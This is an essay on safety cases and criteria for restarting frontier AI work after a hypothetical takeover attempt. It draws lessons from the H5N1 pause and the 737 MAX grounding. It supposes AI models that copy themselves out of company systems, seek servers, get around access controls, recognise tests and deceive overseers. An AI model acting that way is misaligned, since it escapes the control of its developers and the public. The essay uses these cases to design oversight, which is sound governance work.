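A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or training run is acceptably safe. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to both developing and deploying a model, including use inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls such safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

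*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would stop the model, that the model is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. A's model has already shown that it can copy itself out of A's systems, which undermines much of the first argument. Nobody will accept that the model is trustworthy soon after it tried to take control, and AI advisers trained in the same way may share its flaw. That leaves the controls, so A would have to show that the model could not get past them even if it tried.

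OpenAI's guidelines would help A build that case. They recommend storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, using partly trained models to attack the training environment, and setting alarms that automatically pause a run. But they cover only reinforcement learning. A's model attempted its takeover while writing software inside the company, so A could have followed every guideline and still needed a separate case for internal use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about a given context, so A would need a new one each time it gave the model more access.

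Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's proposals might not be enough, but that fully carrying them out would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice. A safety case also gives critics specific claims to challenge. If A claims that its model cannot reach the monitoring system, an evaluator can spend a week trying to disprove it.

### Bird flu research and the Boeing 737 MAX

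In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop work that could make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals. Two of their teams had created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, and critics feared that one could escape or that someone could copy the method. The researchers planned a 60-day pause, but it lasted just over a year.

The researchers who had paused their work on H5N1 bird flu ended the pause themselves in January 2013. They said they had explained the benefits of the work and its safety measures, and that governments and the World Health Organization had had time to review their rules. Laboratories did not have to pass a common test first. Researchers restarted only in countries that had decided on their conditions, so those with American funding had to wait for new US rules, which came out the next month. The argument over the research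 continued, and the US government paused funding for some of it in 2014.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX had much clearer criteria. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, did not ground it until 13 March, after most other major regulators had done so.

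The FAA kept the Boeing 737 MAX grounded for 20 months. Boeing had to change the flight-control software so that it compared two sensors instead of relying on one, and limit how often and how strongly it could act. Airlines had to separate some wiring, retrain pilots in simulators, and test each stored aircraft before it carried passengers. During the review, FAA pilots found another fault in the flight computer, which Boeing had to fix. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and European regulators did so in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

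The 737 MAX grounding is the better precedent for a restart after a takeover attempt, because Boeing had to satisfy the FAA. But the FAA could identify the faulty software and test whether the new version worked. Company A cannot locate the part of its model that led it to seek servers. Even good criteria cover only the faults that people know to look for. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a fault unrelated to the software.

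### Who decides, and what happens if they disagree

OpenAI decides for itself when a model may advance from research to internal use and then to release, and it requires a safety review before each step. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. This arrangement can work when one company pauses, but in an industry-wide pause, companies have little reason to trust a competitor's committee.

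In an industry-wide pause, the companies should supply the evidence, outside evaluators should test it, and a separate body should decide when work may resume. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could write the tests. It would be a poor choice for making the decision, because all three companies would want to restart. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A government institute would still need protection from officials who wanted to favour one company.

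Evaluators will sometimes disagree, so the voting rule matters a lot. Suppose three evaluators examine A's model independently. Each has a 20% chance of clearing it if it is dangerous and a 10% chance of rejecting it if it is safe.

| Rule | Dangerous model cleared | Safe model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree to clear it | 0.8% | 27% |
| Two of three are enough | 10% | 3% |

Requiring unanimity is worth the extra delays before a model gets internet access or goes to customers, because a mistake there may be impossible to undo. A majority could be enough for training in isolation. A dangerous model that behaves well may fool all the evaluators, so the risk of clearing one is probably higher than 0.8%.

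While a dispute lasts, work should stay at the last stage that the evaluators approved. A technical panel could hear both sides and rule within two weeks. Both sides' opinions should be public, except for details that would help an attacker.

### Automatic expiry or a decision to restart

A pause that expires automatically protects companies from a slow or hostile official. But if company A needs four months to retrain its model and the pause lasts 90 days, it can go back to its old methods a month before its results arrive. If someone must approve the restart, A has to wait for those results, but an understaffed decision-maker could keep a safe laboratory closed for months by doing nothing.

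The four-week provisional stop should expire by default, but after that, any laboratory where the cause of the takeover attempt is also present should need approval to restart. Whoever decides should have to answer each application within 30 days and give reasons, so that the laboratory can challenge a refusal in court.

### Restarting together or one at a time

A simultaneous restart would keep the companies in roughly the same relative positions. But if B were ready six weeks before A, it would have to wait for A, the company whose model attempted the takeover. At the four-month doubling rate, B would give up a 27% increase in the length of tasks its models can complete. B would then have less reason to test quickly, and everyone would want A to pass even if it should not.

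Staggered restarts reward the companies that fix their models soonest. They also let the others learn from the first restart, so that a flaw everyone had missed might appear at one laboratory instead of four. But they could start a race to pass the tests. Evaluators could slow that race by making every stage last at least two weeks and telling the other companies immediately about any problem. The evaluators should set the timetable themselves, because competitors that agreed on restart dates would be taking an antitrust risk.

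### Commercial pressure and impossible criteria

Boeing kept predicting an early return to service for the 737 MAX. In December 2019 the head of the FAA told the company that its schedule was unrealistic and that it seemed to be pushing the agency to move faster. The FAA kept the plane grounded for another 11 months. An evaluator paid by the company it was assessing would find it harder to resist such pressure.

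AI laboratories face similar pressure. Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public. A company under this pressure is more likely to reinterpret a criterion than to abandon it, for example by deciding that its safeguards are "sufficient" after all. AiNews highlights a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework about competitors that release models without comparable safeguards, which OpenAI could also invoke. A competitor's release makes waiting more expensive without making the waiting company's model any safer.

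The best protection is to set the pass marks before anyone sees the results and to publish the evaluators' verdict before work restarts. Companies could still ask to change the pass marks, but they would have to publicly explain why.

Criteria can also be so strict that no company could meet them. Suppose A had to show, through testing alone, that its model would fail no more than once a year at a million runs a day. If A ran 1,000 two-day tests at a time, it would need about 6,000 years. A company that expected to wait that long would probably leave the agreement, and its competitors might follow.

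One alternative is to compare a model with its predecessor. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to exceed its authority. Such a test is achievable, but it would be a bad rule for A because its previous model is the one that attempted the takeover. Another option is to set the limit for the whole system, so that A could use strong isolation and monitoring to make up for a modest result from the model.

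If every company fails a criterion, evaluators should report why, because the criterion may still be reasonable. If the tests are too crude to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, evaluators need better tests. If the models keep trying to take control, the companies should not resume work, however long the pause lasts.

### Applying the criteria to laboratories A to D

Suppose that by the end of the fourth week, investigators have traced A's incident to a reinforcement-learning step that rewarded the model for getting around access controls. B uses the same step, and its current model copied itself out when B ran the scenario. C trains its models in much the same way but never adopted that step.

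| Laboratory | Evidence after four weeks | Work that may restart | What it must still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cause reproduced; no retrained model yet | Isolated experiments; training without the step or internet access | The new model passes unseen scenarios and cannot alter the monitoring |
| B | Uses the step; its model also copied itself out | The same as A, plus its half-finished pretraining run | The same as A |
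| C | Never used the step; 3,000 clean runs, few of which the model recognised as tests | Monitored internal use | No serious problem in two weeks of monitored use before it releases the model |
| D | Says it does not use the step; no outside check | D never stopped | Evaluators confirm its training records and its model passes the scenarios |

C could finish its 3,000 two-day test runs in six days if it ran 1,000 at a time. It would then release its model about a month later than planned. A and B might need several months, mostly for retraining. B could finish sooner than A because it can use A's findings and has no break-in to investigate. B should not have to wait for A.

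D has no paused work to resume, so the criteria give it no reason to cooperate unless a law or an important supplier requires the tests. If D opens its records and passes, B and C can stop worrying about this flaw at D. If D refuses, B will be tempted to skip the unseen test scenarios and resume work. B could make up some of the lost time by continuing pretraining and any reinforcement learning that does not use the suspect step. But it should keep isolating the model that copied itself out, because D's refusal does not make that model safer.
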